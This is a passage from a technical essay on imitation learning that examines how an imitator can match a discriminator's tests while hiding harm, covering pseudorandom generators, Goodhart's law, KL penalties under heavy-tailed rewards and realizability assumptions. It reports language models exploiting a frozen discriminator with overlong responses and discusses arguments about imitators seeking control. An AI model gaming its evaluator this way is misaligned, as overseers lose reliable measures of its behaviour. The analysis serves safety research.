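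For a given test function f with values between −1 and 1, the demonstrator's value in each state differs from the imitator's average by at most 1. The coin toss that determined the rule in that state also determined the sign of this difference, so over N states the differences mostly cancel. By Hoeffding's inequality, a standard bound on averages of independent quantities, the probability that the overall difference exceeds ε is at most 2·e^(−Nε²/2).

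A discriminator with 34 inputs and two hidden layers of 100 units has 13,701 parameters. If each takes 32 bits to store, there are 2^438,432 such networks. For ε = 0.01, about 6.1 billion states are enough for some rule to go undetected by all of them, and with 8.6 billion almost every rule does. So this harm can still occur when the imitator must be a real policy. The imitator can cause it by tossing a coin, which requires no knowledge of the rule and which GAIL's entropy term favours.

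The example is weak because its demonstrator follows a rule with no pattern, which takes a table of about a gigabyte to store, and nobody drives that way. If a compact procedure generates the demonstrator's safe actions, a discriminator somewhat larger than that procedure can compute the safe action and compare it with the one taken. The example applies to real demonstrators only to the extent that their judgement is more complicated than the discriminator.

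A discriminator large enough to contain a copy of a deterministic imitator's policy can also test whether an action equals the imitator's choice. This test function is 1 when it does and −1 otherwise, so it averages 1 for the imitator and 1 − 2d for the demonstrator, where d is the share of the demonstrator's time in which the two would act differently. The moment gap is therefore at least 2d. If the moments match exactly, the imitator must agree with the demonstrator everywhere the demonstrator goes, however complicated the demonstrator's rule is. This test doesn't work on the coin-tossing imitator, which has no fixed choice to compare with.

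### Pseudorandom generators

With the counting argument, a large enough discriminator can still detect the imitation. Chen, Li and colleagues (2022) prove a stronger result in *Minimax Optimality (Probably) Doesn't Imply Distribution Learning for GANs*. Under an assumption from cryptography, a generator can fool a discriminator far larger than itself.

A pseudorandom generator is a fixed procedure that stretches a short string of m random bits, the seed, into a longer string of d bits that no efficient test can distinguish from d truly random bits. A test is efficient if it can be run by a circuit whose size grows no faster than some power of m. The generator is local if each output bit depends on only k bits of the seed, where k stays constant as m grows. Chen and colleagues assume that there are local generators whose output length d grows like m^c for some c greater than 1.

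Nobody has proved that a large neural-network discriminator can be fooled, but cryptographers widely believe it. The leading candidate generator, due to Oded Goldreich, picks d random sets of k seed bits and applies the same small formula to each set. According to Chen and colleagues, several broad families of attack, including linear algebra and statistical queries, provably fail against it. A proof without any assumption looks remote. Chen and colleagues show that if someone proved that an explicit generator fools even shallow networks slightly larger than their input, the proof would settle a famous open problem in circuit complexity.

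The construction starts with the fact that a small network of ordinary hidden units can compute any formula on k bits, so a local pseudorandom generator is also a neural network of constant depth. Its output is far from uniform, because m seed bits give at most 2^m of the 2^d possible strings. With m = 50 and d = 200, at most one string in 2^150 can appear. If flipping one bit counts as a distance of 2, the Wasserstein distance between the output and the uniform distribution is at least 1.

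No discriminator network of polynomial size can give the two distributions noticeably different averages. If one did, comparing its output with a suitable threshold would be an efficient test that breaks the generator, which contradicts the assumption.

The rest of the proof extends this to continuous data. The construction treats groups of output bits as the binary digits of numbers between 0 and 1, and feeds those numbers into a network that produces the target distribution. A steep ramp function at the input turns Gaussian noise into seed bits. The result covers any target that a constant-depth network of polynomial size can produce from uniform noise, as long as no distribution on 2^m points comes close to it. For every such target, there is a constant-depth generator whose output is a fixed Wasserstein distance from the target, yet no discriminator of polynomial size, depth and steepness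 can tell the two apart.

Chen and colleagues also tested this with a 50-bit seed, 200 output bits and a formula on five bits that multiplies three of them by the logical AND of the other two. They trained four discriminators, with one to four hidden layers of width 200, to separate the output from uniform strings. The test loss never fell below that of random guessing. This fits the theorem, but it shows only that standard training did not find a distinguishing network. Training might have failed in the same way on a long parity function, even though a small network can compute one.

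### Which harms can hide this way?

The theorem does carry over to some imitation tasks. Suppose the task is to choose a 200-bit encryption key. The demonstrator tosses 200 coins, and the imitator tosses 50 and stretches the result to 200 bits. The whole key is one action, so nothing in the environment rules this policy out. No efficient test separates the two sets of keys, but an attacker who knows how the imitator works has to try only 2^50 keys. At a billion attempts per second that takes about 13 days, whereas trying all 2^200 keys is infeasible.

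The imitator has to hide its seed. Suppose instead that it chose one bit at a time and computed the probability of each from the bits already visible, as a language model does with words. Multiplying those probabilities gives the probability of the whole key, which is at least 2^(−50) for every key the imitator can produce. At most 2^125 keys can have a probability above 2^(−125), which is a 2^(−75) fraction of all 200-bit keys. A discriminator with a copy of the policy could therefore flag every key whose probability exceeds 2^(−125) and catch all of the imitator's keys and practically none of the demonstrator's.

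The example of the keys is also unusual because the harm is hard to recognise. If a cost is not too steep and a network of polynomial size can compute it, then it belongs to the discriminator class, and its expected value is nearly the same for the imitator and the demonstrator. A collision is easy to compute from positions and speeds, so a pseudorandom imitator cannot crash noticeably more often than the demonstrator. Chen and colleagues similarly suggest that output may be good enough for every practical use if no efficient algorithm can distinguish it from the target. The remaining harms involve someone with more computing power than the discriminator or with information unavailable to the discriminator, such as an attacker who knows how the keys are made.

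### Does training find such policies?

All of these results prove that a deceptive solution exists, but Chen and colleagues think ordinary training is quite unlikely ever to produce their generator. Arora and colleagues prove that the game between generator and discriminator can have an approximate equilibrium in which the discriminator does no better than guessing, but they add that training by gradient descent may not find it.

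Padala and Gujar (2018), in *Generative Adversarial Networks (GANs)*, describe mode collapse as a widely observed problem in which a trained image generator loses variety and keeps producing the same few images. But a good discriminator might still detect this loss of variety, so mode collapse alone is weak evidence that the discriminator was too small.

*Black-Box On-Policy Distillation of Large Language Models* (2025) provides more direct evidence by applying adversarial imitation to language models. In its method, generative adversarial distillation (GAD), a small model imitates the written responses of a larger one, and a discriminator's score is the reward. In one comparison, the discriminator was frozen after an initial training phase. Within about 300 steps, the imitator was exploiting it with responses of up to 1,300 tokens (words or pieces of words), far longer than the demonstrator's.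 When the discriminator kept learning alongside the imitator, no exploitation appeared over thousands of steps. Length is one of the easiest properties of a text to compute, so the network's capacity does not explain the failure. Freezing the discriminator reduced its class to a single function, and the imitator was rewarded for scoring as high as it could on that function.

Continuously updating the discriminator alongside the policy can make learning less stable. This happened in *Generative Adversarial Post-Training Mitigates Reward Hacking in Live Human-AI Music Interaction* (2025), which adds a discriminator to keep a policy that plays chords from exploiting a different reward. After a warm-up phase, the method updates the discriminator only when the policy's recent average score passes a threshold, which corresponds to a rating of about 0.63 on a scale where 1 means certainly real.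 Until then, the discriminator is frozen and the policy optimises against a fixed function.

A discriminator that keeps learning can also lose what it has learned. Ma, Lahrichi and colleagues (2026) note in *Persistent Negatives for Adversarial Black-Box On-Policy Distillation* that GAD trains the discriminator only on the imitator's latest responses. A fault that the imitator has temporarily stopped producing therefore drops out of training, even if the imitator could produce it again. They replaced half of each training batch with comparisons from earlier steps and measured how often the discriminator picked the demonstrator's response out of a pair. Under ordinary GAD, accuracy fell below the 50% expected from random guessing six times in 748 updates, with a low of 41.4%. With the older comparisons, it fell below 50% once.

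An accuracy of 41.4% means that the discriminator usually scored the imitator's responses higher than the demonstrator's. Reversing its scores would have identified 58.6% of the pairs correctly, so a network of the same size could have told the two apart better than chance at that moment. These dips are therefore signs that the discriminator lagged behind the imitator rather than that it was too small. They come from one training run per method, and Ma and colleagues caution that the measure mixes changes in the discriminator with changes in the imitator.

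The imitator was far from a perfect match. GAD's discriminator averaged 89.4% accuracy over the run. Accuracy on pairs cannot exceed 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between the two distributions of responses, so that distance must have averaged at least 0.54. A study of the harm that remains after matching would need a much closer match.

The best evidence that a discriminator's computing power matters comes from *Escaping the Verifier*, by Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025). They trained language models to imitate expert answers. A critic, also a language model, compared an expert's answer with the model's, and the model earned a reward when the critic mistook its answer for the expert's. On a set of mathematics problems, a model with 1.5 billion parameters reached 41.3% accuracy when the critic could reason in writing before deciding, and 35.9% when it could not.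 Training also used a store of past answers to guard against forgetting, and removing it lowered accuracy to 35.4%.

The critic is trained only to recognise the expert and never receives a signal for right answers, so correctness is an unstated objective here. How well imitation achieves it seems to depend on how easily the critic can check it. In a number puzzle where checking an answer is simple, the imitator came within 3.3 percentage points of a model trained directly on correctness. On the mathematics problems, where checking can be as hard as solving, it was 9.6 points behind at the same model size. This is what one would expect if the critic's computing power limits which unstated objectives imitation can achieve. But the two tasks differ in other ways, and the critic shares its weights with the imitator, so removing the critic's reasoning may also have directly made the imitator worse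 at mathematics.

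## Is this a case of Goodhart's law?

In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart observed that a statistical regularity tends to collapse once someone uses it for control. The popular version is "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For an imitation learner, the measure is the discriminator's score, and training makes a good score the target. But the designer wants behaviour that does no more harm than the demonstrator's.

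Goodhart's law fits some of the earlier constructions well and others hardly at all. The pressure towards harm usually comes from whatever else training optimises, or from the imitator being too weak to match the tested features and also take care, rather than from matching itself.

### The four variants

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) defines a Goodhart effect as one where optimisation causes the statistical relationship between a goal and its proxy to collapse. It distinguishes four variants, which often occur together.

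Regressional Goodhart occurs because selecting for a noisy proxy also selects for the noise. Suppose the proxy is the goal plus independent noise, both normally distributed around zero with the same spread. A candidate that scores 10 on the proxy has an expected goal value of 5. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an overview of theoretical problems with AI agents, calls this the easiest variant to beat, because anyone who knows the amount of noise can discount the score. Among imitators, it accounts for rare catastrophes that get past a finite test. If 100 policies each have an accident in 1% of runs, and a tester keeps those that complete 100 runs without an accident, about 37 pass. Their accident rate is still 1%, so they are neither safer nor more dangerous than the policies that failed.

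Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation moves into a region where the old relationship no longer holds. Manheim and Garrabrant give the example of a learner that fits a simple curve because the higher-order terms are small in the observed data, and then optimises into a region where they are large. The robot arm that matched the mean and variance of the force on each plate is an example. If force is normally distributed, those two numbers determine how often a press is dangerous, but they don't if the arm uses only two levels of force. The arm that tossed one coin for all 20 plates is similar, because the frequencies at each step determine the frequencies of whole runs only for policies without memory.

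In both cases, though, the demonstrator's own behaviour would score just as well, so optimising the match does not favour the dangerous version. The language model that wrote overlong responses for a frozen discriminator is a clearer case of Goodhart's law, because its score could rise above the demonstrator's.

Causal Goodhart occurs when someone changes the proxy without changing whatever linked it to the goal. A teacher who alters grades does this, since the pupils learn nothing more. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) describes a case in which informative answers are both longer and better, but rewarding length makes answers longer without making them better. The broken vase is another example. In a person, attentiveness causes both a steady hand and a tucked elbow, so a steady hand is good evidence that the vase is safe. Training changes the gripper's path directly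 and need not produce anything like attentiveness.

Adversarial Goodhart requires an agent with a goal of its own. Despite its name, GAIL doesn't meet this condition in the vase example, because its policy gains nothing from breaking the vase. The predictable encryption keys are closer to adversarial Goodhart, because an attacker who knows how the imitator generates them can benefit from the weakness.

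The subtype of Goodhart's law that Manheim and Garrabrant call the cobra effect fits ordinary imitators well. The name comes from a story about colonial India in which a bounty on dead cobras led people to breed them. In Manheim and Garrabrant's model, the agent's new goal is its old goal plus the regulator's metric. An imitator trained to match the demonstrator while also saving energy has an objective of exactly this form.

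The parity and pseudorandom policies show what a test can miss, but they don't fit any variant of Goodhart's law. The law concerns how optimising for a test makes it less reliable, and there is no sign that ordinary training finds these policies.

### Does matching create any pressure towards harm?

Some researchers conclude that imitation escapes Goodhart's law, because an imitator cannot do better than a perfect match, while a system that maximises a reward can always gain by going further. Cohen and Hutter argue in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe* that training a highly advanced imitator aims at "a target that is fundamentally existentially safe", namely being indistinguishable from humans. No human has ever gained total control over humanity, and very few would accept human extinction if they did. An imitator that took control and then allowed extinction would therefore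 be a very poor imitation, and easy to recognise as one.

The online post *Simple argument that imitation learning is the easiest route to alignment* adds that a faithful model of a person already contains that person's values, so nobody has to specify them separately. But it also says that the model must stay faithful in new circumstances and over long periods, and that this is hard.

The opposing argument is that the target of training is a set of policies, all those the discriminator cannot distinguish from the demonstrator's. On this view, anything else that training rewards selects among those policies, as GAIL's entropy bonus did in the vase example.

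*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) describes a related problem that arises when a learner maximises a reward while staying close to a Bayesian imitator. Such an imitator weights many possible explanations of the demonstrator's behaviour by their probability, so it leaves some probability on strange actions that the recordings don't rule out. The learner can exploit these actions, because staying close to the imitator excludes only what the demonstrator is known never to do.

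The two sides disagree partly because they are considering different tests. Cohen and Hutter discuss an imitator that is hard to tell from a human in general, and a harm that nobody could overlook. A vase that breaks outside the discriminator's inputs is therefore not a counterexample to their claim, but their argument gives little reassurance about vases, because it depends on the harm being conspicuous. The second view better describes the limited discriminators that people train, because systems trained with them nearly always optimise something besides the match.

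It is less clear whether an imitator could acquire a second objective that nobody gave it. *Imitation learning considered unsafe?*, another online post, argues that human decisions come from planning, so a competent imitator would probably contain a planning process, which might optimise for a goal of its own. Cohen and Hutter respond to six arguments of roughly this kind. One, which they trace to a 2008 text by Eliezer Yudkowsky, is that good prediction requires choosing what to attend to, those choices serve a goal, and most goals are easier to reach with control over humanity.

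They reply that such a subroutine's choices have only ever affected the computation it belongs to. A model in which those choices have no further effects explains everything the subroutine has observed and is simpler than one in which they affect the outside world, so the subroutine is unlikely to give the second model much weight. The reply is a reasonable answer to the fear of a deliberate takeover, but it doesn't address the vase, because choosing between two motions with equal scores doesn't require any model of the outside world.

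### When does optimisation drive omitted attributes down?

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives conditions under which leaving something out of an objective is guaranteed to do harm. In its model, a person values L attributes of the world and prefers more of each. Raising any attribute uses up a shared resource, and each attribute has a minimum value. A robot maximises a proxy that depends on fewer than L attributes and increases with each of them.

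Their first theorem is that if the robot's optimisation settles on a final state, every attribute the proxy omits is at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resource to raise an attribute in the proxy, and score higher.

The second theorem gives a condition under which optimising the proxy eventually brings the person's utility to any given level or below, however low, provided that some omitted attribute can fall far enough. The condition is that, for every level of utility, the set of feasible states at least that good is closed and bounded. This roughly means that a large enough change in any direction makes the world either infeasible or undesirable. The condition is also necessary for a guarantee covering every such proxy. It typically holds because of diminishing returns: as an attribute grows, each further unit of resource devoted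 to it adds less and less utility.

Their example is a system that recommends content. The designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being, and utility is the sum of the four. Each attribute has a minimum of zero here, and their squares can add up to at most 100, so the best state has all four at 5, for a total of 20. We can compare a system that maximises the sum of revenue and engagement with imitators that match a demonstrator on those two features.

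| | Sum of squares available | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity plus well-being | Total utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Demonstrator | 100 | 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| Maximiser of revenue and engagement | 100 | 7.07 | 7.07 | 0 | 14.1 |
| Matched imitator | 100 | 5 | 5 | anything from 0 to 10 | 10 to 20 |
| Matched imitator with half the resources | 50 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 10 |

An imitator's objective also omits some attributes, and the imitator may face the same kind of resource limit. But its score does not keep increasing with revenue and engagement, because a discriminator penalises values both above and below the demonstrator's. Once the imitator matches those values, lowering diversity frees resources that cannot improve its score. The first theorem's proof therefore fails, and diversity can end up anywhere in its range. The second theorem's guarantee fails for the same reason. The lack of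 pressure to lower diversity is only partly reassuring, since the worst matched imitator reaches a total of 10, below the maximiser's 14.1.

The pressure to lower omitted attributes returns if training also rewards saving resources, because lowering them then improves the score again. It also returns when the imitator is weaker than the demonstrator. If the imitator has half the resources, matching revenue and engagement uses everything available, so diversity and well-being fall to zero. Without the requirement to match, the same system could have set all four attributes to about 3.54, for a total of 14.1. The same tradeoff applies to a robot that is slower than a person and can match the person's speed only by taking less care.

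### Can an imitator stay close and still cost far more?

Developers also optimise other objectives openly. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a common way to train chatbots, they start from a language model that has learned to imitate text. They train a second network, the reward model, on people's judgements of responses. They then optimise the language model for that reward, with a penalty for moving too far from the starting model. The penalty is usually the KL divergence, which for an optimised distribution P and a reference distribution Q is

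D(P‖Q) = Σ P(x) · log( P(x)/Q(x) )

The KL penalty is supposed to prevent Goodhart effects by keeping the model where the reward is accurate. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) prove in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that whether it can do so depends on whether the reward distribution is heavy-tailed, meaning that the probability of a reward above t falls more slowly than any exponential function of t.

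If Q is heavy-tailed, then for any number M and any ε > 0, some distribution P has a mean above M and a divergence from Q below ε (their Theorem 1). If Q is light-tailed, a bound on the divergence also bounds the mean of P, which approaches the mean of Q as the divergence goes to zero (Theorem 2).

To prove the first theorem, they raise the probability of values above some large t to c/t. Those values then add at least about c to the mean. If T(t) is their original probability, the divergence is at most about

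(c/t) · log(1/T(t))

With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t, so this expression stays constant. With a heavy tail, the logarithm grows more slowly, and the expression shrinks to zero as t increases.

For example, suppose Q is a Pareto distribution, in which values start at 1 and exceed t with probability t^(−2). Its mean is 2. Values above 10,000 have a probability of one in 100 million and an average of 20,000. Now raise their probability to one in 1,000 and scale down the rest slightly:

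mean = 0.999 × 2 + 0.001 × 20,000 ≈ 22

D(P‖Q) = 0.001 · log(0.001/0.00000001) + 0.999 · log(0.999) ≈ 0.0105

The mean has risen elevenfold with a divergence of about 0.01 nats. Moving the threshold further out raises the mean and lowers the divergence.

| Threshold | Original probability of exceeding it | New probability | New mean | Divergence in nats |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10⁻⁸ | 1 in 1,000 | 22 | 0.0105 |
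| 1 million | 10⁻¹² | 1 in 10,000 | 202 | 0.0017 |
| 100 million | 10⁻¹⁶ | 1 in 100,000 | 2,002 | 0.0002 |

By contrast, 0.0105 nats can raise the mean of an exponential distribution from the same starting value of 2 to only about 2.3. Raising it to 22 takes about 7.6 nats.

The theorems also apply to costs. Let Q be the distribution of losses for a human trader, and P the distribution for an imitator. Kwa and colleagues mention financial returns as a known heavy-tailed case. In the first row of the table, the imitator's expected loss is eleven times the trader's, yet the moment gap between them is at most 0.002 for test functions between −1 and 1, well within a tolerance of 0.01. If the divergence is zero, the two distributions are identical and have the same mean. But if the losses are heavy-tailed, any positive divergence, however small, allows the imitator's expected loss to be arbitrarily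 large unless losses are capped.

The theorem concerns disasters that already happen, very rarely, to the demonstrator. If the demonstrator Q never breaks a vase and the comparison includes the vase, an imitator P that sometimes breaks one has an infinite divergence D(P‖Q). Behavioural cloning usually controls the opposite quantity, D(Q‖P), which penalises new disasters much less. If the imitator has one disastrous run in 200 and is otherwise perfect, D(Q‖P) is −log(0.995), or about 0.005 nats, however severe the disaster is, so the failure doesn't require a heavy tail.

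Theorem 1 proves only that such distributions exist. A reward maximiser searches for high rewards, but training doesn't normally search for high costs. The theorem therefore shows that matching the features doesn't guarantee low costs, but it doesn't show that high costs are likely. The danger is greater when high costs accompany the reward being optimised, as they would if a trading imitator fine-tuned for profit learned to make much larger bets.

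Even for rewards, Kwa and colleagues do not think training will necessarily find these policies. With a fixed penalty weight, they consider it more likely that the reward and the divergence both grow, in which case performance on the true goal may improve too. They are more worried about training with a fixed limit on divergence, where the optimiser can make rare exploits more extreme by giving up quality in its ordinary responses.

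### Are real rewards heavy-tailed?

Kwa and colleagues tested two open reward models, a 1.4-billion-parameter model built on Pythia and the 7-billion-parameter Starling. They scored 30,000 random sequences of 1,024 tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 shorter texts written by a chatbot. Most of the score distributions looked roughly normal, and therefore light-tailed, but Starling's scores on random tokens were ambiguous.

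They also searched for token sequences to which Starling gives unusually high rewards. The best one was a very poor exploit, because using it in 1% of responses would require a KL divergence of 13.35 nats and raise the average reward by less than 0.03.

These results are reassuring about the two models but provide limited evidence about extremes. In the Pareto example, the important values originally had a probability of one in 100 million, and a sample of 30,000 has only a 0.03% chance of containing one. The search reached more extreme values, but Kwa and colleagues note that it could cover only a tiny part of more than 10²⁰⁰⁰ possible sequences. A neural network's scores also provide little evidence about the tail of real-world losses.

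In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) confirm that a KL limit can fail under heavy tails and propose a stricter divergence. Some of their experiments deliberately make the rewards heavy-tailed, so those experiments do not show how common such rewards are.

A light tail is also insufficient if the error in the proxy depends on the goal. Kwa and colleagues prove that when both are light-tailed and independent, and the goal has no upper limit, weakening the penalty makes the expected goal arbitrarily high. Yet earlier experiments with reward models had found that strong optimisation lowers true quality. They suggest dependence as the explanation. In their own illustration, the goal is normally distributed, and the proxy has a large error only when the goal lies between −1 and 1. The highest proxy scores then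 come almost entirely from that range. (They give the limit of the expected goal as 0. It should be 1, since high totals favour the top of the range, but either way it stops improving.)

Commenters on *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty*, an online post about this work, raised the same difficulty. One expected error and utility to have similarly heavy tails, and concluded that almost any outcome is possible if the two are not independent.

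*On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (2024) writes the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy that is independent of the goal, and studies the expected value of the goal when the proxy exceeds a threshold. In *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025) use the same setup to work out two cases in which the discrepancy depends on the goal.

In the heavy-tailed case, large discrepancies tend to come with small values of the goal. If the discrepancy exceeds t with probability t^(−2), the goal's expected value falls from 1 to about 0.0001 at a threshold of 100. A lighter power-law tail makes that value fall faster, because the same large discrepancy then indicates an even smaller value of the goal.

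In the other case, the goal and the discrepancy are both normal and may be correlated. Majka and El-Mhamdi find that the expected goal still rises without limit as the threshold increases, and they call this benign. But their conclusion depends on the assumption that the goal varies more than the discrepancy. For a goal with variance a, a discrepancy with variance b and a covariance of c, the expected goal changes by (a+c)/(a+b+2c) for each unit increase in the proxy. With a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, this is −0.25, so higher proxy scores mean a worse outcome even though both tails are light. This would happen with a robot arm if its score depended mostly on speed and faster motions were usually careless.

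## Which realizability assumptions would rule the harm out?

A learning problem is realizable when the learner's models include the true answer. In imitation learning, the term covers several assumptions, and papers often adopt more than one. The table separates four of them.

| Assumption | What it says | What can happen without it |
|---|---|---|
| Cost realizability | The true cost is a weighted sum of functions in the discriminator class, plus a constant | A perfect match can hide harm |
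| Policy realizability | The imitator's policy class contains the demonstrator's policy | The policy with the smallest moment gap may be a harmful one |
| Shared information | The learner sees every variable on which the demonstrator acts | The imitator takes the right actions at the wrong moments |
| Visible optimality | The demonstrator is optimal for some cost in the discriminator class | Methods that rely on a competent demonstrator can misread its behaviour |

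Policy realizability, shared information and visible optimality do not prevent the harm, even together. Suppose the robot arm beside the vase observes every variable, including the flag and the position of its own elbow, and its policy class contains the demonstrator's policy. Suppose also that the demonstrator lays the table as fast as possible and the discriminator measures speed, so the demonstrator is optimal for a visible cost. An imitator that works at the same speed but breaks the vase immediately still matches every feature the discriminator tests, and its cost is 99λ higher at γ = 0.99.

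Cost realizability limits the harm, and so does visible optimality if the demonstrator is the only optimum. But both limits require a small moment gap, which a learner can be sure of reaching only if some policy in its class behaves like the demonstrator.

### A route the robot cannot take

Suppose a person carries plates to a kitchen through a narrow passage and arrives after 10 steps. A robot is too wide to follow at that speed without touching the wall. Its only two policies are to edge through cleanly and arrive after 35 steps, or to keep the person's pace and scrape the wall. The only feature records whether the carrier is in the kitchen. At γ = 0.99, a carrier that arrives at step n and stays there spends 0.99^n of its discounted time in the kitchen.

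| | Share of time in the kitchen | Moment gap | Wall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Person | 0.90 | | clean |
| Robot, slow | 0.70 | 0.20 | clean |
| Robot, fast | 0.90 | 0 | scraped |

Here, minimising the gap pushes the robot towards scraping the wall. In the vase example, the discriminator gave no signal for or against the careless motion, so the harm was possible but not certain. If the robot scrapes the wall in a share q of its runs and edges through in the rest, the gap is 0.2·(1−q), which shrinks as q grows. A designer who accepts a gap of at most 0.05 gets a robot that scrapes the wall in at least 75% of runs, and tightening the limit to 0.01 raises that to at least 95%.

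Adding a feature for the scrape makes the true cost expressible but may do little to protect the wall. Suppose the feature is 1 at the moment of contact, in step 5, and 0 otherwise. One step accounts for about 1% of the discounted time, so scraping in every run produces a gap of only 0.0095 on this feature, compared with 0.2 for arriving late. The mixture that minimizes the larger gap scrapes in about 95% of runs. The guarantee for expressible costs still holds, but a heavy cost that lasts one step requires a large weight on the feature, which loosens the guarantee. If the feature is instead 1 for as long as the wall is marked, the best mixture scrapes in 17% of runs.

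Arbital's *Against mimicry*, a post from Paul Christiano's blog on AI control, gives an early informal version of the problem. A person stacks blocks in about 3 seconds in 95% of attempts and knocks the pile over in the other 5%. A robot needs 10 seconds to stack the same blocks, but it can knock them over almost exactly as the person does. The post argues that, by many natural measures, the robot imitates the person best by knocking the pile over every time. The designer would much rather the robot stacked the blocks slowly, which the person never demonstrates.

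The calculation mostly confirms this. If the robot always fails, its KL divergence from the person's behaviour is −log 0.05, or about 3 nats, while any chance of slow success makes the divergence infinite. The Jensen-Shannon divergence, which an unlimited GAIL discriminator measures, is 0.66 for a robot that fails 5% of the time and stacks slowly otherwise, and it falls steadily to 0.59 for one that always fails. Total variation distance is 0.95 for both robots, so it does not separate them. The discriminator can already test every difference in behaviour in this example, so a richer class would not help.

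One remedy is to change the demonstrations. Arbital's *Mimicry and meeting halfway* describes a scheme in which the person must still complete the task but also tries to pass for the machine, while the machine tries to pass for the person. The person would then stack the blocks slowly. In the passage, a person who took 35 steps would give the slow robot a gap of 0 and the scraping robot a gap of 0.2, so matching would select the clean policy. The scheme only works if the person and the machine can do the task so similarly that the evaluator cannot tell them apart, which is impossible if the person can only walk and the machine can only crawl. And if the robot had another policy that was both slow and clumsy, that policy would match just as well, so whether the robot scraped the wall would again depend on chance.

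### Guarantees for a demonstrator out of reach

Policy realizability, the assumption that the learner's policy class contains the demonstrator's policy, often fails in practice. A human driver reads hand signals that a car's sensors may miss, and a humanoid robot's joints do not move like a person's. In *Efficient Imitation Under Misspecification*, Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues (2025) ask what a learner can still achieve when this assumption fails.

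Their first algorithm, STILE, ignores computing time. It takes every pair of policies in a finite class and finds the bounded function that best separates their occupancy measures. It then picks the policy whose averages on all these functions stay closest to the demonstrator's. If the learner knows the transition probabilities and has N recorded state-action pairs, the shortfall is at most

3/(1−γ) · min over policies of Σ |ρ_im(s,a) − ρ_dem(s,a)|, plus a sampling error that shrinks like 1/√N

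This holds for every reward between 0 and 1, so it needs no feature list. However, it does not protect the wall. If the state records only the moment of contact, the sum is about 0.02 for the scraping robot and at least 0.4 for the slow one, so STILE also selects the scraping robot. A scrape counts as at most one bad step because every reward is between 0 and 1.

Comparing every pair of policies is also infeasible for neural networks, and querying the demonstrator cannot replace the search in general. *Agnostic Reinforcement Learning* (2025) shows that if the demonstrator lies outside the policy class, a learner gains no statistical advantage from access to the demonstrator's Q-value for any action in any state. In the version that Espinosa-Dice and colleagues cite, the learner needs a number of queries proportional to the number of policies, which can be as large as 2^H for runs of H steps,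 or about a billion at H = 30.

Their practical algorithm, GUITAR, therefore relies on extra structure. It plays the usual game between a reward function and a policy, but it starts practice runs in recorded states, so the policy search stays near those states. With unlimited recordings of the demonstrator, their main bound is

V_dem − V_im ≤ H·ε_Π + H²·ε + H·√(ln|R|/n)

where R is the reward class, n is the number of rounds and ε is the error of the policy search in each round. The term ε_Π measures the learner's limitations. At the states the demonstrator visits, it compares the most that any change of action could gain with the most that the learner's own policies could gain, and takes the worst case over policies and rewards in the two classes. More practice lowers ε, and more rounds shrink the last term, but nothing removes H·ε_Π. With ε_Π = 0.05 and runs of 100 steps, it allows a shortfall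 of 5 out of a possible 100. This fixed price grows only in proportion to H as long as ε_Π itself stays bounded.

In one experiment, a simulated four-legged ant had to cross a maze in which a barrier blocked the demonstrator's path. GUITAR started practice runs in states from the best policy available to the ant. Of the methods that practised in the maze, only GUITAR solved it; those that started from the entrance or from the demonstrator's states failed. GUITAR also learned faster than ordinary inverse reinforcement learning when the learner's limbs differed in length and range from the demonstrator's. However, these tests supplied GUITAR with recordings of the best available policy, which designers rarely have, and measured only each task's built-in reward.

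The theory still assumes that the reward class contains the true reward. Espinosa-Dice and colleagues define the best available policy as the one with the smallest worst-case shortfall over that class. With only the kitchen feature, the best available policy for the robot in the passage scrapes the wall. Starting practice in the states that policy visits would teach the robot to scrape sooner.

Other results weaken policy realizability. *Learning When to Stop* (2026) measures the failure of realizability by the probability that the best policy in the class departs from the demonstrator at any point in a run, and proves that performance degrades gradually as this probability rises. The robot in the passage departs in every run, so the probability is 1 and the result gives little assurance. *Multi-agent imitation learning with function approximation* (2026) calls its version of the assumption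 weak and common, but acknowledges that its algorithms would lose their guarantees without it. It cites single-agent work by Moulin and colleagues as a possible way to drop the assumption.

The simulator may also be the obstacle. In *Robust Learning from Observation with Model Misspecification*, Viano, Huang and colleagues (2022) recorded a demonstrator in one environment and trained the imitator in another with different masses or joint friction. A policy that reproduces the recorded movements in the second environment may not do so in the first. Their method gives an opponent control of some moves during training, which forces the policy to keep a margin for error. With a suitable amount of interference, its policies transferred better than those of the standard method. But the opponent chooses the moves that the discriminator scores worst, so it doesn't train the policy to avoid harms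 that the discriminator doesn't detect.

### Contexts hidden from the learner

When the demonstrator acts on a variable that the learner cannot see, the learner usually cannot copy its policy either. In the five-lever task from Swamy and colleagues, let ε be the flipping probability of the right-or-wrong signals. If a policy pulls the correct lever in a share p of its pulls, the share of positive signals is

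x = ε + p·(1−2ε)

A difference in x between demonstrator and imitator therefore corresponds to a difference in p that is 1/(1−2ε) times as large. At ε = 0.45 the factor is 10, so a gap of 0.01 in the signals allows a gap of 0.1 in correct pulls. At ε = 0.5 no weight is large enough, and the hidden context puts the reward outside the span of the visible features. If the demonstrator always pulls the correct lever at this ε, an imitator that picks one lever at random and never changes produces exactly the same visible runs, though it chooses correctly in only one run out of five. Even a discriminator with unlimited memory cannot tell the two apart.

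For smaller ε, the signals contain enough information, but the learner has to interpret its own history correctly. Suppose the demonstrator pulls the correct lever 90% of the time, signals flip 30% of the time, and the learner's first random pull is followed by the signal "wrong". Behavioural cloning learns from runs in which the demonstrator made every pull, so it treats its own first pull as evidence that the lever is correct. By Bayes' rule, its confidence in that lever rises from 20% to 79%, because a competent demonstrator would probably not have pulled a wrong one. A learner that updates only on the signal lowers its confidence to 10%.

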